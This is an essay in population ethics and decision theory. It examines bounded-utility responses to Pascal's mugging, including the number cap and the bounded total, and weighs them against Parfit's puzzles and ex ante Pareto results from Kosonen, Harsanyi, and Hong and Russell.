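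### Bounding the difference an agent makes

An agent could avoid depending on people it cannot affect by bounding the difference its action makes to total welfare. Let D be total welfare if the agent acts minus total welfare if it does nothing, and let utility be C·D/(|D| + C), where C is the bound. The ancient Egyptians' welfare is the same in both totals, so it cancels out. Any offer or threat with probability p is worth at most p·C, however many people have lived.

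In a talk on the subject, Greaves says that thinking in terms of making a difference is often fine, since it directs attention to what people can control. But *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, Thomas and colleagues, 2022) shows that combining this way of thinking with risk aversion leads to violations of stochastic dominance. To illustrate why, let C be 10 billion, and suppose that if the agent does nothing, a coin toss will decide whether 20 billion happy people exist. The agent can either leave the coin alone and add one life, or swap the meanings of heads and tails and add two lives.

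Reversing the coin is better than just adding one life, because it gives the same chance of 20 billion people and one more life in either case. But the agent treats reversing it as an even chance of creating or preventing 20 billion lives. Gains and losses of that size nearly cancel, and the utility curve is so flat there that the two lives added by reversing the coin have an expected utility of only about 0.22. Adding one life without reversing the coin has a utility of almost 1, so the agent chooses the worse option.

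Greaves and colleagues also prove that these preferences can lead to a strong form of collective defeat, in which agents who all follow them produce a worse result, by the standard they share, than they could have. This can happen with only two agents. Each can create 10 billion happy lives for certain or gamble on creating 30 billion. One agent's gamble succeeds if a coin lands heads, and the other's succeeds if the same coin lands tails. Judged by the difference each option makes, the certain option has a utility of 5 billion and the gamble has an expected utility of 3.75 billion. Each agent therefore chooses the certain option whatever the other does, and together they create 20 billion lives. If both had gambled, they would have created 30 billion for certain.

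If total welfare had a ceiling, both agents would see that 30 billion is better and could agree to gamble. Counting only the difference an agent makes leaves the ancient Egyptians out of the calculation, but it also leaves out the other agent, whose choice matters here.

*Better difference-making views*, a forum post, looks for versions that avoid some of these problems. One idea is to compare outcomes by rank, the best with the best and the worst with the worst, regardless of which events produce them. In the coin example, this would show that the reversal changes only the number of extra lives. Another idea is to stop treating inaction as the default. But most of the revised views make the comparison between two options depend on whether a third is available, and the post notes that they could favour risky bets even more than simple expected value does.

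### Person weights and duplicates

Wei Dai's person weights deal with people no one can affect better than either main remedy does. If the weights are fixed, an outcome's utility is a sum of separate contributions, so these people add the same amount to every option. Utility is also bounded if welfare per life is bounded. This gives Russell's combination of separability and bounded utility without requiring a boundary around each galaxy.

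The weights also fail Compensation, for a similar reason. If everyone at the easily described addresses dies, adding happy people at addresses that take far longer to specify may never make up for the loss. If the agent is unsure how large the universe is, the weights may not be fixed, in which case the background population matters again.

Under Hanson's leverage penalty, utility still equals total welfare, so the welfare of a known background adds the same amount to every option.

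Vassar's rule of counting identical lives once is almost always separable. The number and happiness of the ancient Egyptians make no difference to the value of saving someone today, unless one of them lived exactly the same life. In a finite universe, such a match is extremely unlikely without deliberate copying. Even the 10^52 future lives in the largest estimate that Tarsney and Thomas cite are a negligible fraction of the possible lives, which number up to about 10^(3×10^84).

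But if there is a probability r that an exact copy of a life exists elsewhere, saving that life is worth only (1 − r)·w, where w is its welfare. In Bostrom's infinite universe, r is 1, so saving the life is worth nothing.

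## Valuing the millionth person less than the first

Under both remedies, a new life adds less to utility when many others already exist, so their verdicts depend on people no one can affect. A new life also adds less when the agent can affect everyone. Suppose C is one million and every life has a welfare of 1, so that U and V are equal. The first person then adds almost 1 to utility, the millionth adds about 0.25, and the ten-millionth adds less than 0.01, although their lives are equally good. One complaint is that the agent treats people unequally. Another is that it doesn't care enough about large numbers.

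### Why nobody is the millionth person

U depends only on total welfare, and V only on total welfare and the number of persons. Neither changes if two people swap places, so no particular person is the millionth. In a world of a million people, removing any one of them lowers utility by 0.25, regardless of birth order. This 0.25 is the difference in utility between two populations, not how much one person counts. If each person counted for 0.25, the million people would have a total utility of 250,000. Their total is 500,000 because each further removal lowers utility by more than the last.

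Suppose an agent follows a rule that counts only the first million people to exist. A fire traps Ann, who was born early enough to count, and Ben, who was not. The agent would save Ann, and would see no value in saving Ben even if he were alone in the building. By contrast, an agent that maximises U or V has no preference between saving Ann and saving Ben, provided they have the same amount to lose.

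Equal treatment might require more than this. John Taurek argued in 1977 that someone who can save either one stranger or five others has no moral reason to save the five, and that saving the larger number does not show equal concern for each person. Parfit (1978) replied in *Innumerate Ethics* that people save the larger number because they give everyone equal weight: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." Both remedies are consistent with Parfit's view, since an agent that maximises U or V will save five people rather than one if they all have the same amount to lose.

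Valuing every life equally doesn't imply that five people count five times as much as one. The essay *On expected utility, part 1* moves from giving every life the same value to treating a thousand rescues as a thousand times better than one. That step also requires the value of saving one person to be independent of how many others survive, which is a form of separability that U violates.

Another of Parfit's arguments against Taurek is a problem for the number cap. Taurek could not understand how pains in different lives add up when nobody feels the total. Parfit answered that fifty headaches in one life can clearly be worse than a migraine, and that fifty similar headaches in different lives involve about as much suffering. If a thousand lesser pains would be worse for one person than a day of agony, he asked, how could no number of them be worse when they are spread across different lives?

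V raises a similar question about good things. With C at one million, a single life with a welfare of one billion is worth almost one billion, but a billion lives with a welfare of 1 are together worth slightly less than one million. A defender of the cap has to explain why welfare adds up without limit within a life but not across lives. Avoiding the repugnant conclusion is a reason to want this result, but not an explanation of why the boundary between lives should matter so much. The question doesn't arise under U, because both cases have a value of about 999,000.

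### Creating people and saving them

A falling value seems less strange when the choice is whether to create people. Hurka thought that many people already see population growth this way, even apart from its effects on those who exist. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, thought most people would accept an upper limit on the value of extra happiness in any period, and would think a world of ten billion people had reached it. Others doubt that creating a life is as good as saving one. Holden Karnofsky, in *Debating myself on whether extra lives lived are as good as deaths prevented*, reports very mixed feelings about treating them as equally good. Also, if the ten-billionth person never exists, nobody can complain of having counted for less.

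Suppose a ship is sinking with a million people on board, nobody else exists, and each passenger would lose a welfare of 1 by drowning. Under U, the first rescue adds almost 1 and the last adds 0.25. The last passenger can object that they would lose exactly as much as the first, no matter how many others are already in lifeboats. Under V, those who drown still count as persons, so every rescue adds 0.5.

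The number cap reduces the value of creating later people without reducing the value of rescuing them, which roughly matches the intuitions. A bounded total can't make this distinction, because a unit of welfare adds the same amount to the total whether it comes from a new person or a rescued one.

The lower value of later rescues makes no difference if the agent can save everyone, but it can matter when the agent doesn't know how many others will survive. Suppose a fair coin decides whether 999,999 passengers drown or reach land. A rescue boat can go to one of two places. At the first, it will save one more person if the others drown. At the second, it will save three more if the others reach land. The first option adds 0.5 to expected U and the second about 0.375, so the agent chooses the first. Each of the three would have as much to lose as the one person, but together they count for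 less because strangers would be safe.

### Scope insensitivity and killing

Scope insensitivity is the tendency for people's concern to change very little when the number of victims changes a great deal. In the *Pascal's Mugging* thread, a participant named Stephen defended the remark about killing 3^^^^3 or 3^^^^^3 puppies that had won Yudkowsky's mock prize. He agreed that scope insensitivity sometimes leads to irrational attitudes, as when someone who would be horrified at killing one person is unmoved by the extinction of humanity. But he denied that it is always a mistake. He argued that a puppy can have only so many different experiences while dying, and that the killings would exhaust them long before reaching 3^^^^^3.

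The commenter g, who had made the remark, then pointed out that he had never called the two killings ethically equal. He had described a feeling, and had said in the same comment that such feelings often need a lot of adjustment before a rational being could accept them.

Stephen's argument supports Vassar's rule of counting identical lives once, but not a curve that falls to a quarter of its initial slope after a million people who are all different. Another participant suggested that the badness of causing deaths might level off because people cannot intuitively grasp the numbers. This could explain why g felt as he did, but our inability to grasp the numbers is a poor reason to think that further deaths matter less.

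Critics of bounded utility object that killing doesn't become acceptable because many people remain. This objection is decisive against a sharp cutoff. If utility equals total welfare up to a cap C and then stays constant, an agent in a world with welfare above C sees nothing wrong with killing people as long as the total doesn't fall below C. With a smooth curve, the agent always counts more deaths as worse.

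A smooth curve avoids indifference to additional people, but it can assign a very small loss to a great many deaths. Suppose a trillion people exist, each with a welfare of 1, and a tyrant kills all but a billion of them. If each death removes the victim's whole welfare, U falls by about 998. It would fall by the same amount if only 999 people existed and all of them died.

When outcomes are certain, the agent still ranks them by total welfare, so it would not kill anyone unless doing so raised the total. This protection is weaker when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the trillion people face a 10% chance of extinction. Expected U is then slightly below 900,000. Nine million people who are certain to survive have a U of 900,000, so the agent would kill more than 999 billion people to remove the risk.

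An agent that caps only the number of persons would much prefer a 90% chance of keeping a trillion lives to keeping nine million for certain, as long as it goes on counting people after they die, because V is then proportional to total welfare. But if the agent counts only survivors, it can raise V by killing people whose welfare is below average. Suppose half a million people have a welfare of 10 and another half a million have a welfare of 1. V is 2.75 million, and killing everyone in the worse-off half would raise it to about 3.33 million. Parfit calls the same implication absurd in a version of the average principle that considers only people who live after the agent acts.

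### Good lives that make the world worse

Even when the cap covers everyone who ever lives, adding a good life can lower V. Suppose a million people have an average welfare of 10, and C is one million. V is then

10^6 × 10^7/(2 × 10^6) = 5 million.

When someone with a welfare of 1 is added, their own welfare raises V by about 0.5. But the larger population reduces the weight of everyone else's welfare, which lowers V by about 2.5. V therefore falls by about 2, although the newcomer has a life worth living and does not affect anyone else's welfare.

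Each unit of welfare for an existing person is worth 0.5, so the agent would reduce someone's welfare from 10 to just above 6 to prevent this birth. This is harder to accept than the falling value of later lives, because a good life now counts as a harm.

Suppose Eve and Adam could have wonderful lives as the only people who ever exist, or a billion billion other people could live instead, with lives almost as good. Parfit finds it hard to believe that the larger population would be worse, but he doesn't find the claim absurd, since nobody in that population would do quite as well as Eve and Adam. He does think it absurd to call the outcome worse if the billion billion people live in addition to Eve and Adam. The number cap gives an acceptable answer here, as it did when Eve and Adam had a hundred children, but it fails when the population is already large and the newcomers are much worse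 off than average.

Parfit's example of France shows how serious this can be. In one future, every nation flourishes, but the French have the best lives. In another, a disease makes nearly everyone outside France sterile, so only the French survive, and they are slightly worse off without foreign art and technology. The average principle favours the second future.

Suppose there are 50 million French people with a welfare of 100 and 10 billion other people with a welfare of 80, and that French welfare would fall to 99 if only France survived. With C at one million, V is about 80 million if all nations survive and 97 million if only France does. With C at 10 billion, V is about 80 times higher if all nations survive than if only France does. A large enough C ranks the two futures correctly, but it also lets muggers offer more.

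A bounded total avoids this problem. Adding the person with a welfare of 1 to the million people at 10 raises U by about 0.008. Cowen rejected a cap on the value of total welfare partly on the grounds that adding a good life would then not always improve the world. This objection holds if the curve becomes flat, but if the curve keeps rising toward its ceiling without reaching it, adding a good life always improves the world, however slightly.

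### Limiting the good but not the bad

Few people believe that suffering matters less when there is more of it, so one might limit the value of good lives but count all suffering in full. Parfit considers such a view. He argues against limiting the badness of suffering by comparing two hells. In Hell One, ten innocent people suffer agony for fifty years. In Hell Two, ten million people suffer just as intensely for fifty years minus a day. Hell Two seems far worse, and Parfit thinks one more person's suffering in this way would be just as bad however many others already suffered.

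Parfit first shows that the view gives a ridiculous result if it counts all suffering separately from the rest of a person's life. A huge population with much better lives than ours could then be worse than the present population, because each life contains some intense suffering. To avoid this, he proposes that suffering in an additional life doesn't make the world worse if the life as a whole is worth living. He calls such suffering "compensated". Suffering in a life not worth living is uncompensated, and he sets no limit on its badness.

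This still leads to what Parfit calls the Absurd Conclusion. Imagine a world where ten billion people have excellent lives, with a welfare of 100 each, and one person has a disease that makes life worse than nothing, with a welfare of −100. The total welfare of the good lives, G, has a value of C·G/(G + C), where C is one million. The badness of bad lives counts in full.

| Copies of the world | People with bad lives | Value of the good lives | Badness of the bad lives | Net value |
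|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 999,999 | 100 | 999,899 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | almost 1 million | 500,000 | about 500,000 |
| 20,000 | 20,000 | almost 1 million | 2 million | about −1 million |

One copy of the world is very good, but 20,000 copies are worse than nothing, although the proportion of happy people is the same. In Parfit's version, the limit applies separately to each period, so the 20,000 worlds have a net value of about −1 million if they all exist in the same century, but about 20 billion if they exist one at a time in successive centuries. Parfit cannot believe that timing alone could change identical lives from very bad to very good. If the limit applies to the whole of history instead, timing makes no difference, but the 20,000 copies are bad whenever they exist.

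In *What's really wrong with the limited quantity view?*, Mulgan (2001) argues that Parfit's argument against limiting the value of happiness fails. He then offers a more general objection, which he thinks defeats the limited quantity view and a broad range of other utilitarian views.

U avoids the Absurd Conclusion because it combines good and bad welfare before applying the limit. Each copy of the world has a positive total, so more copies always raise U. But the badness of suffering then depends on how happy other people are. Creating someone with a welfare of −100 lowers U by about 100 in an empty world, but by about 10^-10 in a world that already contains one copy. Creating the same person lowers V by about 100 in the first case and 0.02 in the second. Parfit denies that other people's happiness can make uncompensated suffering less bad.

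Limiting both sides ranks the two hells as expected, but it has a problem with larger ones. Let the formula be U = C·W/(|W| + C), with C still at one million, and let each victim in Hell One have a welfare of −100. U is about −999 for Hell One and −999,001 for Hell Two, so Hell Two is about a thousand times worse. Suppose a third hell has ten trillion victims whose lives are as bad as those in Hell One. Its U is almost −1 million, only about 999 lower than that of Hell Two. The nearly ten trillion additional victims therefore count for about as much as the ten people in Hell One.

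Under the number cap, Hell Two also ranks far below Hell One, but a much larger hell can rank above a smaller one. If the ten trillion victims have a welfare of −90 instead of −100, V is about −90 million, compared with −90.9 million for Hell Two. The agent would therefore prefer ten trillion people in agony to ten million in slightly worse agony.

Parfit finds the repugnant conclusion much less implausible than the principle that suffering matters less as its total grows. He therefore proposes removing the limit on the value of good lives and avoiding the repugnant conclusion in another way. One possibility is that lives below some level of quality are worth living for the people who live them but add nothing to the value of the world. Another is that no number of mediocre lives is worth as much as one blissful life.

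Neither proposal stops a mugger, who can promise any number of blissful lives. An agent that wants protection from both offers and threats needs limits on both sides. It then has to accept that additional victims in a large enough hell hardly matter. Raising C restricts this to larger hells but also makes the agent easier to mug.

### When the limit applies only to gambles

Someone who bounds utility only as an attitude to risk can answer many of these complaints. On this view, the goodness of an outcome is total welfare, which has no upper or lower limit. The millionth person adds as much goodness as the first. The tyrant's killings are bad in proportion to the number of victims, and the hell with ten trillion victims is about a million times worse than Hell Two. In the *Pascal's Mugging* thread, Krishnaswami used the function f/(f + 1) to argue that unbounded functions have no advantage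 in expressing preferences. This is true if the agent knows what each option will lead to.

The agent can also explain why it saves the one passenger instead of the three, without claiming that the three are worth less. It wants to make the worst outcome, in which almost everyone drowns, a little less bad. People show similar caution when they buy insurance, even though it costs them more on average than it pays out.

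Defenders of the number cap cannot give this reply, because V changes the ranking of outcomes even when there is no risk. For example, adding the person with a welfare of 1 lowers V by about 2.

When total utility is bounded, the reply moves the problem from how outcomes are valued to how the agent chooses. The agent would still kill more than 999 billion people to remove a 10% risk of extinction, while admitting that this destroys almost all the expected goodness. Kosonen shows that combining bounded utility with an additive view of goodness can also make an agent choose prospects that are better for no one and worse for some.

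## Choosing against everyone's expected welfare

An agent with a ceiling on total utility can reject a prospect (a set of possible outcomes with their probabilities) even though it is better for everyone. Suppose Ann and Bob are the only people who exist, and the ceiling, C, is 10. In prospect X, a fair coin decides whether they both have a welfare of 10 or both have 0. In prospect Y, they both have 4.9 for certain.

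| | Heads | Tails | Expected welfare of each | Expected U | Expected V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 each | 0 each | 5 | 3.33 | 8.33 |
| Y | 4.9 each | 4.9 each | 4.9 | 4.95 | 8.17 |

An agent that maximises expected U chooses Y, although Ann and Bob each have higher expected welfare under X. With a number cap, the agent chooses X, because V for two people is always 10/12 of their total welfare.

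Choosing Y violates ex ante Pareto, the principle that one prospect is better than another if it gives every person higher expected welfare. "Ex ante" means before the outcome is known. The principle is attractive because an agent that cares only about people's welfare seems to have nobody for whose sake it could reject X. Concern for equality doesn't justify choosing Y, since Ann and Bob are equally well off in every outcome.

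Hong and Russell (2024), in *Paradoxes of Infinite Aggregation*, stress that the principle concerns what is better for people, judged by a single set of probabilities. It therefore doesn't require an agent to follow people's mistaken preferences. Mahtani (2017), in *The ex ante pareto principle*, raises a different problem. A person's prospects can depend on how that person is described. If Ann and Bob are evenly matched in a race, each has an even chance of the prize, but "the winner" is certain to get it. Mahtani argues that the principle gives inconsistent results unless something restricts which descriptions can be used. This problem doesn't affect the choice between X and Y, because there Ann and Bob always have the same welfare as each other, so every description gives the same prospects.

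The loss can be much larger than a tenth of a unit. If 10 billion people exist and C is 10 billion, the agent prefers giving everyone 0.84 for certain to an even chance of giving everyone 10. Each person then loses more than four fifths of their expected welfare.

### Kosonen's result

Kosonen proves that no curve avoids such violations. The agent in the proof ranks outcomes by total welfare and maximises the expectation of a utility function that is bounded above and below. If total welfare has no limit, the curve must flatten somewhere, and where it does, the agent will refuse some gambles that raise one person's expected welfare and affect nobody else.

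One reply is that the prospect with the highest expected welfare for a person may not be the best one for that person. Bernoulli's hypothesis says that it is, and someone who rejects the hypothesis can say that Ann and Bob should be cautious too. Suppose a prospect's value for each of them is the expectation of 10w/(w + 10), where w is welfare. X is then worth 2.5 to each and Y about 3.29, so the agent that chooses Y does what is best for both.

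Kosonen answers that the agent's caution depends on how well off other people are, while a person's own caution need not. Suppose Alice's good follows the same curve. She can have a welfare of 4 for certain, which is worth 2.86 to her, or toss a fair coin for a welfare of 20 or 0. The gamble is better for her because it is worth 3.33 on average. Now suppose the same coin also decides the welfare of nine other people, whatever Alice does. Each of them has 10 if she would win and 0 if she would lose.

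| | Total welfare if Alice would win | Total welfare if Alice would lose | Expected U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice gambles | 110 | 0 | 4.58 |
| Alice takes 4 | 94 | 4 | 5.95 |

The agent rejects the gamble because Alice would win only when everyone else is already doing well, even though the choice makes no difference to the others.

The general proof uses an even chance of gaining or losing some amount of welfare d. It relies on a version of Pareto that also covers ties, under which a prospect that is at least as good for everyone is at least as good overall.

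1. Suppose the gamble is at least as good for Alice as leaving her welfare unchanged. The agent must then rank it at least as high, whatever the total welfare W is.
2. The possible gain in utility, from W to W + d, must therefore be at least as large as the possible loss, from W to W − d.
3. If this holds at every W, equal steps up in welfare never add less utility than the step before. After n steps, utility has risen by at least n times the first step, so it has no ceiling.
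4. If the gamble is worse for Alice, the same reasoning applied to falling welfare shows that utility has no floor.

An agent with both limits therefore violates Pareto whether Alice should seek risks, avoid them or be neutral.

The number cap also has a problem if people should be cautious. In the first example, Y would then be better for both Ann and Bob, but an agent that maximises the expectation of V would still choose X. The cap can avoid this by replacing welfare in the average with each person's own utility, the quantity whose expectation that person should maximise.

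That works neatly only if everyone should have the same attitude to risk. Cibinel (2024), in *Welfare and autonomy under risk*, compares a policy that gives two people 5 each with a policy that gives one of them 10 and the other 0, with each equally likely to get the 10. The first policy is better for both people if they are cautious, and reasonably so, while the second is better for both if they enjoy risk. But the total is 10 in every outcome, so U and V rank the policies equally in either case. Averaging the people's own utilities would respect their attitudes to risk, but Cibinel shows that such views can give people's welfare different priority merely because those attitudes differ, even when no risk is involved.

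### From Pareto to adding up welfare

Besides ruling out particular choices, ex ante Pareto limits how an outcome's utility can depend on people's utilities. Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if expected utility theory holds both for each person's good and for overall good, and ex ante Pareto connects the two, then an outcome's utility is a weighted sum of the utilities of the people in it. The weights are equal if the agent is impartial. Beckstead and Thomas later applied the theorem to moral theories in place of people.

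McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2020), in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming expected utility theory. For a fixed population, they use three principles:

- **Anteriority:** two prospects are equally good if each person has the same chance of every level of welfare in both.
- **Reduction to Prospects:** if everyone is certain to end up equally well off, the overall ranking matches the ranking for a single person.
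- **Two-Stage Anonymity:** swapping people's places makes no difference, even if the swap happens in only part of a lottery.

The proof starts with any prospect and shuffles people's places at random. Two-Stage Anonymity implies that the shuffled prospect is as good as the original. Everyone now has the same chances as someone equally likely to be in any of the original places. Anteriority implies that the shuffled prospect is as good as one that gives everyone these chances and also guarantees that they all end up equally well off. Under Reduction to Prospects, prospects of this last kind are ranked as they would be for one person. So if each person should maximise expected welfare, the agent must maximise expected total welfare.

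The choice between X and Y involves only equal outcomes, so Reduction to Prospects is enough to rule out Y if Bernoulli's hypothesis is true. A defender of the ceiling could reply that each person's good follows whatever curve makes Y the right choice, but the agent would still violate Anteriority. Suppose one coin toss gives Ann and Bob either 1 each or 0 each, and another gives 1 to one of them and 0 to the other. Each person has an even chance of 1 either way, so under Anteriority the two tosses are equally good. With C at 10, expected U is 0.83 for the first and 0.91 for the second, while V ranks them equally.

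If the agent violates Pareto only slightly, its utility must stay close to a weighted sum of individual utilities. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, proves that if no violation exceeds a certain size, the group's utility differs from a weighted sum by at most half that size.

Giving up Pareto also weakens the case for using total welfare. The forum post *Utilitarianism is irrational or self undermining* notes that an agent can maximise the expectation of a bounded function of total welfare, but questions why it should then add up welfare. The remaining support is the direct intuition that two of a good thing are twice as good as one. Utilitarians also use Pareto against rival views. According to *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto* (2022), a standard objection to one form of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when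 they go to people who are worse off, is that it violates Pareto. A utilitarian who adopts a ceiling is open to the same objection.

Kosonen considers three ways out, including removing the ceiling and ignoring very small probabilities. Removing the ceiling means accepting unbounded utility. Harsanyi's original theorem can't support this for unlimited populations, because its axioms include continuity, which unbounded utility violates. Ignoring very small probabilities violates Pareto too. Hong and Russell imagine a lottery that gives a cake to one of a million people. If a one-in-a-million chance counts as zero, the lottery is worth nothing to any of them, yet someone is certain to get a cake.

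The third is to maximise average welfare, which stays bounded if welfare per life is bounded. Kosonen objects that on this view adding people with bad lives can be better than adding people with good ones. The number cap has the same implication. Suppose C is 10 and 100 people each have a welfare of 100, so that V is about 909. Adding one person at −10 lowers V to 900, but adding 100 people at 1 lowers it to about 481.

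### When chance decides how many people exist

Averaging can also violate Pareto when the size of the population is uncertain. *Ex-Post Average Utilitarianism Can Be Worse for All Affected* (Gustafsson and Spears 2023) gives an example with two equally likely states. Ann exists only in the first.

| | State 1 | State 2 | Expected average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect A | Ann 1, Bob 1 | Bob 7 | 4 |
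| Prospect B | Ann 1, Bob 9 | Bob 1 | 3 |

The choice makes no difference to Ann. Bob has an even chance of welfare 7 or 1 under A, and of 9 or 1 under B, so B is better for him whatever his attitude to risk. The average principle still favours A, because Ann's existence halves the weight of Bob's welfare in the state where B benefits him. The example involves no bad lives and doesn't require judging whether existing is better for Ann than not existing.

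Gustafsson and Spears note that variable-value views conflict with the same Pareto principle. With these figures, the smooth number cap violates the principle only if more than (C + 1)/3 people are in Ann's position. When C is 10, it takes at least four people, and with four the expected V is about 4.85 for A and 4.79 for B. When C is 10 billion, it takes more than 3.3 billion people.

That many people could easily be at stake if the agent is unsure how crowded the universe is. Suppose C is 10 billion, 10 billion people are alive here, and there is an even chance that another 100 billion live out of reach. One policy gives everyone here one extra unit of welfare if the others don't exist, and a second gives everyone here five extra units if they do. The second policy is better in expectation for everyone it could affect, but the agent chooses the first because a unit of welfare counts six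 times as much in the emptier universe.

The bounded total does no better in Gustafsson and Spears's example. With C at 10, two people in Ann's position are enough for U to rank A above B. An agent that adds up welfare without a limit always chooses B.

### The cost of satisfying Pareto

In a fixed population, the number cap satisfies ex ante Pareto because it doesn't limit how much welfare can count. Suppose Ann and Bob can either have 10 units of welfare each for certain or take a shared 10^-16 chance of 10^18 each. The long shot gives each of them an expected welfare of 100, so ex ante Pareto requires choosing it, and an agent that maximises the expectation of V does so. Any agent that satisfies ex ante Pareto must be reckless about welfare per life if it is unbounded. Someone who thinks the long shot is obviously bad for Ann and Bob therefore has a reason to reject Bernoulli's hypothesis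 and, with it, the version of Pareto that uses expected welfare.

Unbounded welfare also brings related principles into conflict. In *A St Petersburg Paradox for Risky Welfare Aggregation*, Goodsell (2020) considers two prospects in which Ann and Bob are certain to exist. In the first, both get the same St Petersburg prize. In the second, a fair coin decides which of them gets 2, and the other gets 4 with probability 1/2, 8 with probability 1/4, and so on.

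| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total in the first prospect | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Total in the second prospect | 6 | 10 | 18 |

Each person has the same chances in both prospects, so by Anteriority they are equally good. But each outcome of the second has two more units of total welfare than an equally probable outcome of the first, so stochastic dominance ranks the second higher. Expected V can't rank them because it is infinite for both.

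Goodsell mentions finite limits on how good or bad a life can be as one way to escape the problem. With such limits, the number cap is no longer reckless about a single life, and it still satisfies ex ante Pareto in every fixed population, provided Bernoulli's hypothesis is true. The limits do little to help the bounded total, since nobody in X or Y has a welfare above 10. A bounded sum of welfare would satisfy Pareto if the number of possible people were also limited, but with a limit of 10^80 people it would offer almost no protection from muggers.

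### Treating the group's risk as important in itself

A defender of the ceiling can also reject ex ante Pareto and claim that risks to a group matter separately from risks to its members. In X, a single coin toss can ruin everyone at once. That claim could justify preferring the toss that always benefits either Ann or Bob to the one that might benefit neither, because neither of them loses expected welfare by it. It is a less convincing reason to choose Y, which is worse for both. If the worry is that humanity might die out, for instance, the agent can value its survival as a separate good, without discounting welfare whenever the total is high.

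Hong and Russell describe consistent views that reject ex ante Pareto but still hold that an outcome is better if it is better for everyone. These views give weight to how people's lives turn out but not to the risks they face. Hong and Russell find this unsettling because a prospect that exposes everyone to a smaller risk of some harm can be worse than one that exposes everyone to a larger risk.

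They also show, however, that defenders of Pareto face a serious problem if there are infinitely many people. In their example, a hotel divides its guests into a red team and a blue team, and each team into groups of 2, 16, 512 and so on, with 2^(n²) people in group n. The hotel tosses a coin until it lands heads, and chooses between two games:

1. In the first game, another toss picks a team. If the first heads comes on toss n, everyone in that team's group n gets a cake.
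2. In the second game, nobody gets a cake if the first toss is heads. If the first heads comes on toss n + 1, everyone in group n of both teams gets one.

A guest in group n has a 1/2^(n+1) chance of a cake in either game, so Pareto ranks the games equally. But the first game always gives out more cakes: 2 instead of none if heads first comes up on the first toss, 16 instead of 4 if on the second, and 512 instead of 32 if on the third. Someone who thinks more cakes are better must either reject Pareto or deny that a prospect is better when it is certain to turn out better.

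The example doesn't depend on unbounded welfare, since nobody gets more than one cake. It gives defenders of a ceiling some reason to doubt that Pareto always holds. But the conflict arises only with infinitely many people, so the example doesn't explain why an agent should choose Y when only Ann and Bob exist.
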